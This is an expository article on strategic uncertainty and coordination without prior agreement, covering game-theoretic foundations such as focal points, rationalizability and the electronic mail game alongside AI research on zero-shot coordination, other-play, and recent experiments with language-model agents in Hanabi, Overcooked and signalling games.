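# Uncertainty about other agents' strategies, and rational play without prior coordination

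## Acting together with nothing arranged in advance

Strategic uncertainty is uncertainty about which strategy another agent will follow, even when everyone knows the game and what each outcome is worth to each player. An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a person, a robot or a piece of software. The uncertainty does the most harm when agents have to act together but have had no chance to agree on how, as when two motorists meet where the road is wide enough for only one car, or a footballer joins a match among strangers. Game theorists have studied such cases since the middle of the twentieth century, and artificial intelligence researchers since the 1980s. Both want to know what a rational agent should do when its best action depends on a partner it has never met, and the partner faces the same problem.

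People routinely coordinate without arranging anything in advance, so it is easy to overlook how difficult this is. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra et al., 2026) describes a video of two driverless Waymo cars at a narrow passage, each trying to let the other through. Giving way is sensible around human drivers, who take the gap, but two cars that both give way block each other, even though neither benefits from the delay.

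### Games, strategies and beliefs

In game theory, a game consists of players, the strategies available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) begins with a small game in which Ann and Bob choose at the same time. Each cell lists Ann's payoff first, then Bob's.

| | Bob: left | Bob: right |
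|---|---|---|
| Ann: up | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ann: down | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Ann and Bob want to match and do not care how, which makes this a pure coordination game. Suppose Ann thinks Bob will go left with probability 0.7. Going up then has an expected payoff of 0.7 and going down 0.3, so up is her best response, the strategy with the highest expected payoff given what she believes about him. If she instead thought the probability was 0.4, her best response would be down. Her best response depends on her belief, which she cannot work out from the table.

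A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others. Up with left and down with right are both equilibria here. So is both players tossing a coin, which gets them a match half the time. Ann and Bob can each play an equilibrium strategy and still get nothing if she has one equilibrium in mind and he has another. Game theorists call this the equilibrium selection problem.

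Theorists often add that the game and the players' rationality are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end. This strong assumption lets players rule out strategies that no rational person would use. Ann can rule out neither up nor down, because each is right for some belief about Bob.

Ann knows what Bob wants but not what he will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes the question "What will the other players do?" as strategic uncertainty and treats doubts about payoffs separately, as incomplete information. John Harsanyi, who founded the study of incomplete information in the late 1960s, argued that all uncertainty about the structure of a game comes down to uncertainty about payoffs. In the models that grew out of his work, a player who learns the others' payoffs can usually be sure what they will rationally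 do. Ann already knows Bob's payoffs exactly, so his assurance that he only wants to match would not help her predict his choice.

Strategic uncertainty matters much less in two-player zero-sum games such as chess, where one side's gain is the other's loss. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) points out that equilibria in those games are interchangeable. A player can use their strategy from any equilibrium and lose nothing if the opponent plays a different one, and an opponent's mistake can only help. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the contrast with two toy games. In the competitive game, an AI that plans for a payoff of 3 gets 7 when the human makes a mistake, while in the cooperative game, an AI that counts on the human to help it reach 8 gets 1, the worst possible result.

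### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard illustration of the cooperative problem. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers, and they earn a reward only if they pull the same one. If every lever pays 1, they can do no better than pull at random and match one time in ten. In a second version, one lever pays 0.9 and the other nine still pay 1.

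Researchers commonly train cooperative agents by self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself, or with partners that learn alongside it, until none of them can improve. In this game a self-play team settles on one of the nine levers that pay 1. Which lever it settles on is an accident of training, but both members settle on the same one, so they score 1 every time. A test known as cross-play pairs one member from each of two such teams. Each pulls its own team's lever, and the two levers coincide with probability 1/9, so the expected score drops to about 0.11. The pair would score 0.9 if both pulled the odd lever instead.

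| Pairing | Levers pulled | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents from one self-play team | The same 1-lever | 1 |
| Agents from two separate self-play teams | A 1-lever each, matching by luck | 1/9, about 0.11 |
| Two agents that both choose the odd lever | The 0.9 lever | 0.9 |
| One self-play agent, one that chooses the odd lever | Never the same | 0 |

The case for the odd lever rests on an assumption: the strangers share a description of the problem but no names or positions for the levers. Neither of them can then single out one of the nine, so each has to treat the nine alike. Say each pulls the odd lever with probability p and otherwise picks among the nine at random. They meet on the odd lever with probability p² and on one of the others with probability (1 − p)²/9, which gives an expected score of

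0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9.

Plotted against p, the score forms a U-shaped curve, so it is highest at one of the ends. It is 0.11 at p = 0 and 0.9 at p = 1. When p is around 0.11, the score falls to about 0.10, which is worse than never choosing the odd lever.

A single agent can reach the same conclusion from its beliefs. Suppose it thinks its partner will pull the odd lever with probability q and is equally likely to pull any of the other nine. The odd lever then has an expected value of 0.9q, and each other lever has an expected value of (1 − q)/9. The odd lever is better once q exceeds about 0.11, so even a fairly weak suspicion that the partner has reasoned the same way is enough to justify choosing it.

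The odd lever is the rational choice only because the agents arranged nothing in advance, and its lower payoff is the one feature that lets both pick out the same lever. If they had exchanged one sentence beforehand, such as "third from the left", pulling the odd lever would give up a tenth of the reward. Hu and colleagues remark that it is the one choice a self-play method aimed at the best team score would never make. The size of the discount hardly matters, since an odd lever that paid 0.2 would still be better than the 0.11 expected from picking among the others at random. In their simulations, self-play agents earned 1 in training but failed with partners they had not trained with, while agents trained by other-play, a method that prevents reliance on arbitrary labels, earned 0.9 in both settings.

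Success also depends on the partner. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) notes that an agent trained as a best response to a population of self-play partners would choose among the nine levers that pay 1, because those partners never pull the tenth. This choice is a correct best response, but it earns only 0.11 on average. Which lever is rational therefore depends on who the partner might be and what the two have in common.

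Treutlein and colleagues give a more practical example in which robots must avoid a collision by swerving left, swerving right or slowing down. Robots trained by self-play settle on a side at random, so they crash half the time when they meet robots from a different training run. Slowing down corresponds to the odd lever, because it takes a little longer but needs no agreement about sides.

### From Schelling to zero-shot coordination

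Thomas Schelling gave the question its best-known form in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Two people have to meet in New York City but cannot talk beforehand, so each must decide where and when to go. When Schelling tried this on his students, many chose the clock at Grand Central Station at noon, according to the American Economic Association. He called an answer that stands out like this a focal point. The pair at the levers share much less knowledge than Schelling's two strangers, and have no famous landmark to help them choose.

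Michael Genesereth, Matthew Ginsberg and Jeffrey Rosenschein brought the problem into artificial intelligence with *Cooperation without Communication* (1986). They worked out what different assumptions about rationality imply for agents that know one another's payoffs but cannot exchange messages. They also proposed judging the rationality of a whole decision procedure as well as that of single actions, which matters when both sides may be using the same procedure.

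In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010), including Rosenschein, challenged AI researchers to build an agent that works well with teammates it has never seen, a problem now called ad hoc teamwork. Their opening example is a bicycle accident in a foreign park. The bystanders all want to help, but they do not know who has a phone or first-aid training, and some of them have no language in common. To evaluate artificial agents, they proposed taking a team that can do the job, replacing a random member with the candidate, and comparing candidates over many teams and tasks. The teammates may be old programs that nobody can alter any more, and they need not be aware that they belong to a team.

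Ten years later, Hu and colleagues introduced zero-shot coordination, a version of the problem that changes what an agent may assume about its partner. They imagined several designers, such as competing makers of self-driving cars, who build agents separately for problems they cannot foresee, and asked which learning rule all the designers should adopt. Pulling the odd lever is justified here because the partner is also built to work with strangers. But the agent has to succeed at the first encounter, whereas work on ad hoc teamwork usually lets it learn about its teammates as they interact.

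### Problems for testing agents

The lever game is too simple to test much, so researchers mostly work with a richer kind of problem, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. In a Dec-POMDP, a situation, called the state, changes step by step. At each step, every agent gets its own view of the state, often an incomplete one, and picks an action based on what it has seen and done so far. The combined actions then determine, possibly with some randomness, the next state and a single reward that all the agents share. A strategy, usually called a policy in this literature, is a rule for choosing an agent's next action from its history. The lever game is about the smallest possible Dec-POMDP, with one step and nothing to observe.

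Most of the experiments use one of two games. One is Hanabi, a card game in which two to five players try to build five coloured stacks, each numbered from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. Players see everyone's cards except their own, and may share information only by using hints from a limited supply. Each hint identifies all the cards of one colour or one rank in a player's hand.

In Overcooked, which Carroll and colleagues adapted from a video game, two cooks work in a small kitchen. They load three onions into a pot, wait for the soup to cook, dish it up and serve it. Both cooks share the reward for each soup, so they do best when they divide the work sensibly and stay out of each other's way.

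Self-play in Hanabi leads to almost exactly the lever problem. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that came to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, which no human would guess. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) found that agents trained with one standard self-play method scored 24.5 points with their own partners and 15.6 with agents from other training runs.

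Overcooked shows a similar gap between self-play and cross-play, but the cause is different. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten agents separately on the Counter Circuit layout. The agents averaged 163 in self-play and 59 in cross-play. The researchers then repeated the training with episodes that started from a wider range of kitchen situations, including ones that arise when separately trained agents play together. Each agent still trained only with itself, but cross-play rose to 140, against 184 in self-play. Most of the failures therefore came from unfamiliar situations, such as items left in unexpected places, and had little to do with incompatible conventions. Because a poor cross-play score does not by itself show a coordination problem, Gessler and colleagues redesigned the game so that cooks lack information their partners may have. On one of the new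 layouts, agents trained in self-play score 145 in self-play and −81 in cross-play.

Results from large language models in 2026 have complicated this picture in both directions. Hayler and colleagues gave models a game called Cat & Dog. Alice sees one of the two animals and can either signal to Bob with a light, which loses no points, or remove the wall between them, which loses the pair 5. Bob then earns the pair 10 points for naming the animal correctly and loses them 10 for a mistake. The light earns 10 if they have agreed on a code, but without one they can still guarantee 5 by removing the wall, which makes the wall the equivalent of the odd lever. Many models used the light anyway. In one episode Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, took "on" to mean cat, while GPT-5.2, as Bob, took it to mean dog. Each had reasoned that its own reading was the usual or natural one. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75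 points even when paired with itself.

Chirra and colleagues had newer models write their strategies as programs and revise them for up to two hours. The models knew the aim was to do well with unknown partners, but they could measure results only in self-play. On the layout where ordinary self-play agents scored −81 with strangers, programs from separate runs of GPT-6 Astra averaged 155 when paired with each other, and those from separate runs of Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 172. Stronger models did better in these experiments, and the chance to revise seems to have mattered a lot. Capability probably doesn't explain everything, because Hayler and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall in Cat & Dog far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

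Memorised solutions are also an unlikely explanation, because GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchen layouts. But Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge the models share from their original training may help their programs work together. It is debatable whether two models that learned from much the same text are strangers in the sense that the lever game requires.

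## Stating what the agents may have agreed beforehand

Two agents that have arranged nothing in advance still share some knowledge. In the lever game, both strangers know how many levers there are, the payoff of each, and that they have to choose the same one. "No prior coordination" therefore comes in degrees, and an agent's designer has to specify which degree applies, because the best lever depends on it.

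### From shared payoffs to shared random seeds

Game theorists worked on a version of this question before AI researchers did. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics (2008), in *Hidden Symmetries and Focal Points*, imagined that each player in an unfamiliar game consults a different game theory adviser. Each adviser will probably call their own client player 1 and list the strategies in an arbitrary order. The two advisers may list them differently, so advice such as "choose strategy A" is useless. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics therefore require a recommendation to be a Nash equilibrium, to give equal probability to strategies that nobody can tell apart without names, and to give indistinguishable players the same advice.

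In an example from Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics, two players choose among four objects. A match on any of three objects pays each player $12, and a match on the fourth pays each $x. Three recommendations meet the requirements: always choose the fourth object, pick at random among the other three, or pick at random among all four with probabilities that leave the other player indifferent. To settle on one, the players need a "meta-norm", a general rule that does not refer to the game at hand. If the rule is to choose whatever is best for both players, they choose the fourth object when x is above 4, because picking at random among the other three pays each player $12/3 = $4 on average.

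The lever game has the same three solutions, worth 0.9, 0.11 and 0.10. Players who share only their rationality, the payoffs and a refusal to rely on names can't count on getting 0.9. They also need to share a general approach, such as "choose the best plan that works without names".

The agents may share something more specific, a learning algorithm, which turns the description of a problem into a strategy. Agreeing on one helps only if it suits the situation. Other-play is suitable here, unlike self-play.

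Common labels allow a perfect score, since both agents can pull the lowest-numbered lever that pays 1. But the agents also need a rule for using the labels. When Hayler and colleagues had language models write programs for the Cat & Dog game, many of the programs tried to use the order of the words. Some put "on" before "off" and paired the lit lamp with the cat, while others treated off and on as 0 and 1 and paired the unlit lamp with the cat. An alphabetical rule would also give opposite answers in English and German, where *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

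Designers could go further and share code and a random seed, the number that fixes every "random" choice a program makes. With the same self-play code, seed and labels, they run the same training twice and get the same lever. If the labels differ, both programs may still choose "lever 4", but that label refers to a different lever for each program.

| What the designers share, besides the payoffs | What their agents can do | Expected score |
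|---|---|---|
| Rationality | Pull any lever, since each is right for some belief | Anything from 0 to 1 |
| Also a refusal to rely on names | Play one of three equilibria | 0.9, 0.11 or 0.10, if both choose the same one |
| Also a rule to take the best such plan | Pull the odd lever | 0.9 |
| Self-play code and labels, different seeds | Pull a 1-lever each, matching by luck | 0.11 |
| Self-play code and a seed, different labels | Pull a 1-lever each, matching by luck | 0.11 |
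| Self-play code, a seed and labels | Pull the same 1-lever | 1 |
| Labels and a rule for using them | Pull the same 1-lever | 1 |

Another of Hayler and colleagues' experiments shows that identical software is not enough by itself. GPT-5.2, playing Alice, removed the wall in about 75% of cases. When the researchers told it that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall in only about 5% of cases, and in the rest it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw. The light then carried no information, so nothing Bob did could have made the signal work.

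People often agree on conventions in words without ever practising together, which is somewhere between sharing an approach and training jointly. Chirra and colleagues tried this in Hanabi by giving coding agents the written conventions of a community of human players. When paired with a bot that follows those conventions, programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 20.3 with the text and 14.9 without it. The bot scores 21.1 with a copy of itself. The text did not help with other bots, which had learned from records of human games (18.2 with it, 19.3 without).

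### The label-free coordination game

When Hu and colleagues introduced zero-shot coordination, they assumed that designers share a learning algorithm but no labels. They left the assumption about labels informal, and Treutlein and colleagues formalized it.

They first define when two descriptions are of the same problem. An isomorphism from a Dec-POMDP D to another of the same length, E, is a one-to-one renaming of the agents, states, actions and observations that preserves the rewards and the probabilities of starting states, state transitions and observations. For example, suppose two agents earn 1 for pulling the same one of two numbered levers. If someone swaps the numbers of the second agent's levers, the agents now earn 1 when their lever numbers differ. The reward table looks different, but the problem is the same. Applying the renaming to any strategy for D gives a strategy for E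 with the same expected reward.

The players in the label-free coordination game are the agents' designers, whom Treutlein and colleagues call principals. Each agent in a true problem D has one principal, and a principal's strategy is a learning algorithm. With two principals, the game goes as follows.

1. Each principal i receives a version of the problem, Dᵢ, drawn at random from all the ways of numbering its agents, states, actions and observations.
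2. The principal runs a learning algorithm σᵢ on Dᵢ, which produces strategies for both agents.
3. A randomly chosen isomorphism fᵢ translates these strategies back into the terms of D.
4. Principal 1 keeps only the strategy for agent 1, principal 2 keeps only the one for agent 2, and the two agents play D together.

Both principals receive the payoff

U(σ₁, σ₂) = E[ J(π₁⁽¹⁾, π₂⁽²⁾) ].

Here π⁽ⁱ⁾ is the translated pair of strategies that principal i trained, and the subscript indicates one agent's strategy in that pair. J is the expected total reward in D, and E is the average over the random numberings, the translations and any randomness in training.

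In the lever game, a self-play algorithm might produce the policy "both pull lever 4". After translation, each principal's lever 4 is equally likely to be any of the nine that pay 1, so U is 1/9. An algorithm that picks the lever with the unusual payoff finds the same lever under every numbering, so U is 0.9. If an algorithm chooses the odd lever only some of the time, the payoff follows the same curve as in the informal argument. The random renumbering ensures that neither agent can single out one of the nine, which was only an assumption in the informal argument.

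The label-free coordination problem is to find one algorithm σ to recommend to both principals, whichever problem from a given set they face. The best σ maximises the average over the set of U(σ, σ), the payoff when both principals use σ. Treutlein and colleagues proved that such an algorithm is also a Nash equilibrium of the game, so neither principal gains by departing from the recommendation alone.

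### Why the formal version was not enough

Treutlein and colleagues defined the problem and solved it, but they disliked their solution. Other-play can leave several equally good but incompatible strategies, so an optimal algorithm needs a rule for choosing among them, and any consistent rule will work. In their implementation, a neural network with random weights assigns a number to every possible course of play. Each principal trains several strategies and keeps the one with the highest average number. If all principals build the network from the same seed, they make the same choice.

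This is optimal by the formula, but the random network is still a convention. The principals are not allowed to agree to pull the third lever from the left, but they can agree on a list of meaningless numbers that serves the same purpose whenever there is a tie. The algorithm therefore still has arbitrary content, even though the problem no longer has labels.

A better tie-breaker would not always help. In one of the test games, one agent has an extra task in the last round, which distinguishes it from the other. Every optimal solution has one particular agent change levers after a mismatch, although the task gives no reason to choose that agent over the other. Treutlein and colleagues would prefer both agents to keep choosing at random until they match, but that strategy scores lower, so no optimal algorithm can learn it.

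They therefore proposed a looser version, in which the principals may agree on high-level ideas for a learning algorithm but may not share implementation details such as random seeds, parameters or code. Each principal then writes the algorithm independently and trains an agent on a randomly drawn problem. The principals may use an idea such as "repeat whatever worked last time", or a preference for simple strategies if they all naturally have it, but they may not share a table of random numbers. Treutlein and colleagues admit that the line between an idea and a detail is vague, and that they have no straightforward way to formalise it.

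### Whether agreeing on an algorithm is already coordinating

One might object that designers who agree on a learning algorithm have already coordinated. Economists debated this point long before the term "zero-shot coordination" existed. *Learning How to Cooperate* (Haller and Crawford, 1990) studies partners who play a coordination game repeatedly and are unsure how the other will choose among its equilibria. The players can use an early success as a precedent and stay coordinated afterwards.

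Goyal and Janssen (1996), in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?*, replied that players can interpret the same precedent differently. Suppose two players, each with two actions, have just chosen matching actions. They could both keep repeating their actions or both keep switching, and either plan would keep their actions matched forever. But one player may have the first plan in mind while the other has the second. More rounds don't remove the difficulty, because any finite record of play fits many rules for continuing. Goyal and Janssen concluded that rational players can learn to coordinate only if they already share some convention, so a theory can explain one convention only by assuming another.

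The label-free game has the same difficulty. The best reply to a self-play partner is to pull one of the nine 1-levers too, so everyone using self-play is also an equilibrium. Principals who had not settled on an algorithm would therefore face the equilibrium selection problem again, with algorithms instead of levers.

Treutlein and colleagues answer that independent training represents the independent thinking people do when they face a coordination problem, and that the agreed algorithm represents their common way of approaching such problems, which people can have without prior discussion. The designers also choose the algorithm before they know which problem their agents will meet, so it can't contain an instruction about a particular lever.

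This answer seems right about the assumption's purpose, but it still requires the agents to share something, which is Goyal and Janssen's main point. A shared idea isn't acceptable just because it is general, since the random tie-breaking network also works on any problem. The assumption is most convincing when a sensible partner would probably have reached the shared idea alone. That is quite plausible for "Don't rely on names your partner may not know" and less so for "Repeat what worked", though most people would find repeating more natural than switching.

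Hayler and colleagues illustrate how little agents may need to share. They assume that developers can agree on a short text, a "coordination-friendly definition", to include in their models' instructions. Their handwritten version, which doesn't mention any game, is an instruction to avoid signals that an equivalent signal could replace and divisions of roles that could just as well be reversed. With this text, models playing Cat & Dog consistently removed the wall. Across nine small games, the text reduced coordination failures in six for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2.

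The text also made the models too cautious. They kept choosing the safe option in games where partners could have formed a convention as they played. The text had much less effect on models that wrote whole programs in a single attempt. An automated search produced a version that was about two-thirds shorter and worked better than the handwritten one for Grok 4.1 Fast. Here the prior agreement amounts to one sentence of general advice.

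### Testing the looser version

Researchers since 2021 have mostly tested the revised version without formally defining it. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs*, state the aim as finding algorithms whose strategies are compatible across implementations, and in particular across random seeds. Most experiments vary only the seed, so the agents still share all their code, which the revised version forbids.

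Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether this shortcut matters in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* They built 22 implementations of other-play for Yokai, a cooperative card game, varying details such as the type of neural network, its starting weights and the learning-rate schedule. They trained eight agents with each implementation and discarded the 11 implementations whose agents played badly even with their own training partners. In the remaining 11, agents scored an average of 4.89 when paired with agents from the same implementation and 4.85 when paired with agents from a different one, a difference well within the margin of error.

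The result is reassuring for other-play in this game, but one team made all the variations from the same understanding of the algorithm. Separate companies might disagree about larger matters, such as which features of a problem count as interchangeable, and the experiment did not vary those. Wolski and colleagues also note that they tested only one game, one underlying learning method and one coordination algorithm. Their measure makes the ban on shared code testable, but it does not define a high-level idea.

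Chirra and colleagues addressed a similar worry about language models. They gave each run of a coding agent a differently worded prompt, so that the resulting programs could not match merely because the prompts were identical. The programs still worked well together.

### When the agents see slightly different problems

All these versions assume that the problem is common knowledge. For agents that learn in simulation, this means that every developer has an exact copy of the simulator, which is a lot to expect if they have never been in touch. *Noisy ZSC* (Anwar, Wan and colleagues, 2023) drops this assumption and gives each agent its own distorted description of the true problem. Only the range of possible problems and the way descriptions get distorted are common knowledge.

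*Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* (Anwar, Pandian and colleagues, 2024) developed the idea with a noisy lever game. The payoffs of three levers vary from round to round around an average of 5. If both agents pull the same lever, they earn its true payoff, and if they don't, they lose 2. Coordinating is easy when both agents know the exact payoffs, because the payoffs almost always differ and both agents can use them to identify the best lever. But suppose the true values are 6, 5.8 and 3, and one agent reads them as 5.6, 6.1 and 3.2 while the other reads 6.3, 5.5 and 2.8. If each agent pulls the lever that looks best to it, the first pulls the second lever and the other pulls the first lever, so they lose 2.

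Anwar and colleagues showed how to turn such a problem back into an ordinary one by building a larger Dec-POMDP, in which the true problem is a hidden part of the state and each agent's distorted description is part of what it observes. This turns an agent's uncertainty about the rules into uncertainty about the state, which Dec-POMDPs already allow for. Everyone knows the larger problem exactly, so existing methods such as other-play apply to it.

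In the experiments, agents that had practised with one fixed level of noise did well with partners whose information was equally noisy. When one partner had better information, the pair did only as well as if both had the worse information. Agents that had practised with many noise levels did better in a 16-round version of the lever game, where each agent sees the other's previous choice. In that game, an agent with very noisy readings could follow a partner with exact ones, and the pair scored about as well as two fully informed agents. There was little improvement when one of the partners had practised at only a single noise level.

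The method still requires common knowledge, but at a higher level, because the agents must agree on the range of problems and on how the noise works. Anwar and colleagues also tested this requirement and found that agents in the repeated lever game still coordinated well when they had only rough estimates of each other's noise, or when they had trained as if all problems in the range were equally likely.

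*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) shows that a small gap in common knowledge can sometimes prevent coordination. Two players each choose A or B, and the right choice depends on whether the situation is a or b. Situation a is more likely. If both choose the action that matches the situation, each earns M. If both choose the other action, they earn nothing. A player who chooses B alone loses L, which is larger than M, and the other player gets nothing, so A is the safe action.

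Only player 1 learns the situation. If it is b, player 1's computer automatically sends a message to player 2's computer. Player 2's computer automatically sends back a confirmation, player 1's computer confirms that, and so on. Each message has a small probability ε of being lost, and the exchange stops when one is lost. Each player sees how many messages their own computer has sent.

In situation a, player 1 chooses A. The rest follows step by step:

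- If player 2 receives nothing, the likeliest explanation is that the situation is a and player 1 is choosing A. Player 2 also chooses A.
- If player 1 has sent one message and heard nothing back, either the message went missing, with probability ε, or it arrived and the reply went missing, with probability (1 − ε)ε. The first is slightly more likely, with a probability of 1/(2 − ε), and in that case player 2 is choosing A. Choosing B therefore risks L more than half the time for a chance at the smaller M, so player 1 chooses A.
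- Player 2, having sent one reply and heard nothing more, is in the same position, and so is each player after every later message.

With ε at 1%, M at 1 and L at 2, choosing B after an unanswered message earns at most about −0.51, while choosing A earns 0. The computers would typically send about a hundred messages before one was lost, so both players would know that the situation is b, know that the other knows, and so on for dozens of levels, yet both would still choose A. If b were common knowledge, both choosing B would be an equilibrium. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) describes this as a sharp discontinuity, because no finite number of levels has the same effect as common knowledge.

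The result does not depend much on the details of the messages. *Faulty Communication* finds that it still holds with more realistic timing and larger groups of players. But it depends on who hears what from whom, and on both players following the reasoning to the end, which real people may not do. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"*, a mediator informs both players in the same way, and they can then choose B while knowing far less about what the other knows.

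For example, suppose the mediator sends each player one message in situation b, and each message independently goes missing with probability ε. A player who receives the message expects the other to have received it too with probability 1 − ε. If players choose B exactly when they hear from the mediator, B earns an average of (1 − ε)M − εL, which beats the 0 from A as long as ε is below M/(M + L). With M at 1 and L at 2, B is still the better choice when almost a third of the messages go missing. The agents in the noisy lever game also get their information separately rather than through a chain of confirmations, so Rubinstein's result does not mean that small differences between their descriptions must ruin coordination. Coordination depends on how confident each agent can be about the other's action when it chooses its own.

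## What rationality alone can settle

Suppose two agents know the game, including each other's payoffs, and their rationality is common knowledge, but they share nothing else. Each may be wrong about what the other will do, but their beliefs must be consistent with everything they know, including that the other is rational.

Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, independently worked out what follows from rationality alone. A strategy is rationalizable if a player can defend it with a chain of beliefs in which nobody makes an irrational choice. Ann's strategy has to be a best response to some belief about Bob. Every strategy she thinks Bob might use has to be a best response to some belief he could hold about her, and so on without end. Bernheim argued that rationality alone rules out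 exactly the strategies that fail this test.

### Deleting strategies step by step

In a two-player game, one can find the rationalizable strategies by repeatedly deleting dominated ones. A strategy is dominated if some other strategy, or some random mixture of others, gives a higher payoff whatever the opponent does, so no belief can justify it. Each deletion leaves a smaller game in which other strategies may be dominated, and one continues until none are. The following game is part of a larger example in Brandl and Brandt (2026), *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality*.

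| | Bob: left | Bob: centre | Bob: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: top | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Ann: middle | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| Ann: bottom | 1, 3 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

1. Bottom pays Ann more than middle in every column, so a rational Ann never plays middle.
2. Bob knows this, so he considers only top and bottom. Left pays him 3 against either, while centre pays 0 and right pays at most 2. He goes left.
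3. Ann knows that Bob is rational and that he knows she is. She expects left, and top then pays her 3 instead of 1.

Ann and Bob each get 3 without arranging anything. But each step uses one more layer of knowledge, and Ann's choice can depend on the last one. If she is not sure that Bob has ruled out middle, she cannot rule out that he will choose centre. If she thinks he will choose centre with probability above 0.4, and left otherwise, her best response is bottom.

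If Ann and Bob instead have to pull the same one of two equal levers, no strategy can be deleted, because each lever is the best choice under some belief about what the other will do. Ann can reason that Bob will pull lever 1 because he expects her to pull lever 1, because he thinks she expects him to, and so on. If Bob reasons the same way about lever 2, they earn nothing, even though neither has made a mistake.

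Common knowledge of rationality does not ensure that two players reach the outcome they both prefer, even when the payoffs are unequal. In another of Brandl and Brandt's examples, matching on one action gives both players a payoff of 2, and matching on the other gives both 1. The worse action is still the best response for a player who thinks the partner will choose it with a probability above 2/3.

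Rationalizable play need not be equilibrium play either. Bernheim gives a game in which each player has four strategies and the only Nash equilibrium is for both to choose their second. The first and third strategies are also rationalizable, because the beliefs that support them form a loop. A plays his first strategy if he expects B's third, and B plays his third if he expects A's third. A plays his third if he expects B's first, and B plays his first if he expects A's first. If both players use only their first and third strategies and are equally good at outguessing each other, they average 3.5 each, compared with 3 in the equilibrium.

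With three or more players, the answer also depends on whether a player may think that the others' choices are linked. *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria* (Brandenburger and Dekel, 1987) describes a game in which the third player can bet on the first player's choice (up or down) or on the first two players coordinating (up and left, or down and right). A correct bet on the first player yields 1, and a correct bet on coordination yields 0.7. If the third player thinks the two coordinated combinations are equally likely and the others impossible, betting on coordination yields 0.7, while betting on the first player yields an expected 0.5. But if the third player has to treat the two choices as independent, the bet on coordination is never best. Once that bet is deleted, further deletion leaves a single outcome.

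Bernheim required a player to treat opponents' choices as independent, arguing that players who do not communicate cannot affect each other's choices. This seems too strict for strangers who may have something in common. Someone who doesn't know which side of the road people drive on in a foreign country can still be nearly certain that two local drivers will choose the same side.

### Beliefs about beliefs

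A player's belief about the other's action is the first level of a hierarchy. The second level is the player's belief about the other's belief, the third is the player's belief about the other's second-level belief, and so on forever. Nobody could write out such a list, so game theorists give each player several possible types, a device Harsanyi introduced. A type specifies an action, a payoff function and a probability for each of the other player's types. Because those types have beliefs of their own, the whole hierarchy follows from a short table.

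Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, illustrate this with a game in which two players, Rowena and Colin, each earn 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing otherwise.

| Type | Chooses | Thinks these are equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| Rowena 1 | A | Colin 1, Colin 2 |
| Rowena 2 | B | Colin 1, Colin 3 |
| Rowena 3 | B | Colin 2, Colin 3 |
| Colin 1 | A | Rowena 1, Rowena 2 |
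| Colin 2 | B | Rowena 1, Rowena 3 |
| Colin 3 | B | Rowena 2, Rowena 3 |

Suppose the real players are Rowena 3 and Colin 3. Rowena is certain that Colin will choose B, because both of the types she considers possible do so. Colin is also certain that she will choose B. Each is choosing a best response, so they are in a Nash equilibrium. Yet Rowena is not sure that Colin is rational. She thinks there is an even chance that he is type 2, who believes she is equally likely to choose A or B. That type chooses B, with an expected payoff of 0.5, when A would give him an expected payoff of 1.

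Players are in a Nash equilibrium, by definition, if they are rational, know their own payoffs and know what the others will do. They need to know little about each other's reasoning. Strangers don't know each other's choices, so the useful question is what can replace that knowledge.

### What players must know to be in equilibrium

Aumann and Brandenburger answer in terms of players' conjectures, the probabilities each player assigns to the others' actions. Here, a player "knows" something if they assign it probability 1, and knowledge is mutual if every player has it, even if they don't know that the others do.

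Aumann and Brandenburger prove that in a two-player game, if both players know the payoffs, that both are rational, and both conjectures (each player's beliefs about what the other will do), then the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. Suppose Colin thinks Rowena might choose A. He knows that she is rational, and he knows her payoffs and her conjecture about him, so A must be a best response to that conjecture. The same goes for every action that either of them considers possible. Each conjecture therefore gives positive probability only to best responses to the other, which is what a Nash equilibrium requires. An earlier theorem by Tan and Werlang assumed common knowledge of all three things, whereas this one requires only that each player know them, not that each know the other knows them.

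Games with three or more players require much stronger assumptions, partly because two players may disagree about what a third will do. Aumann and Brandenburger's theorem for these games requires mutual knowledge of payoffs and rationality, common knowledge of the conjectures, and a common prior. Players have a common prior if they would all assign the same probabilities to every event before receiving any private information, so they disagree only because they have learned different things.

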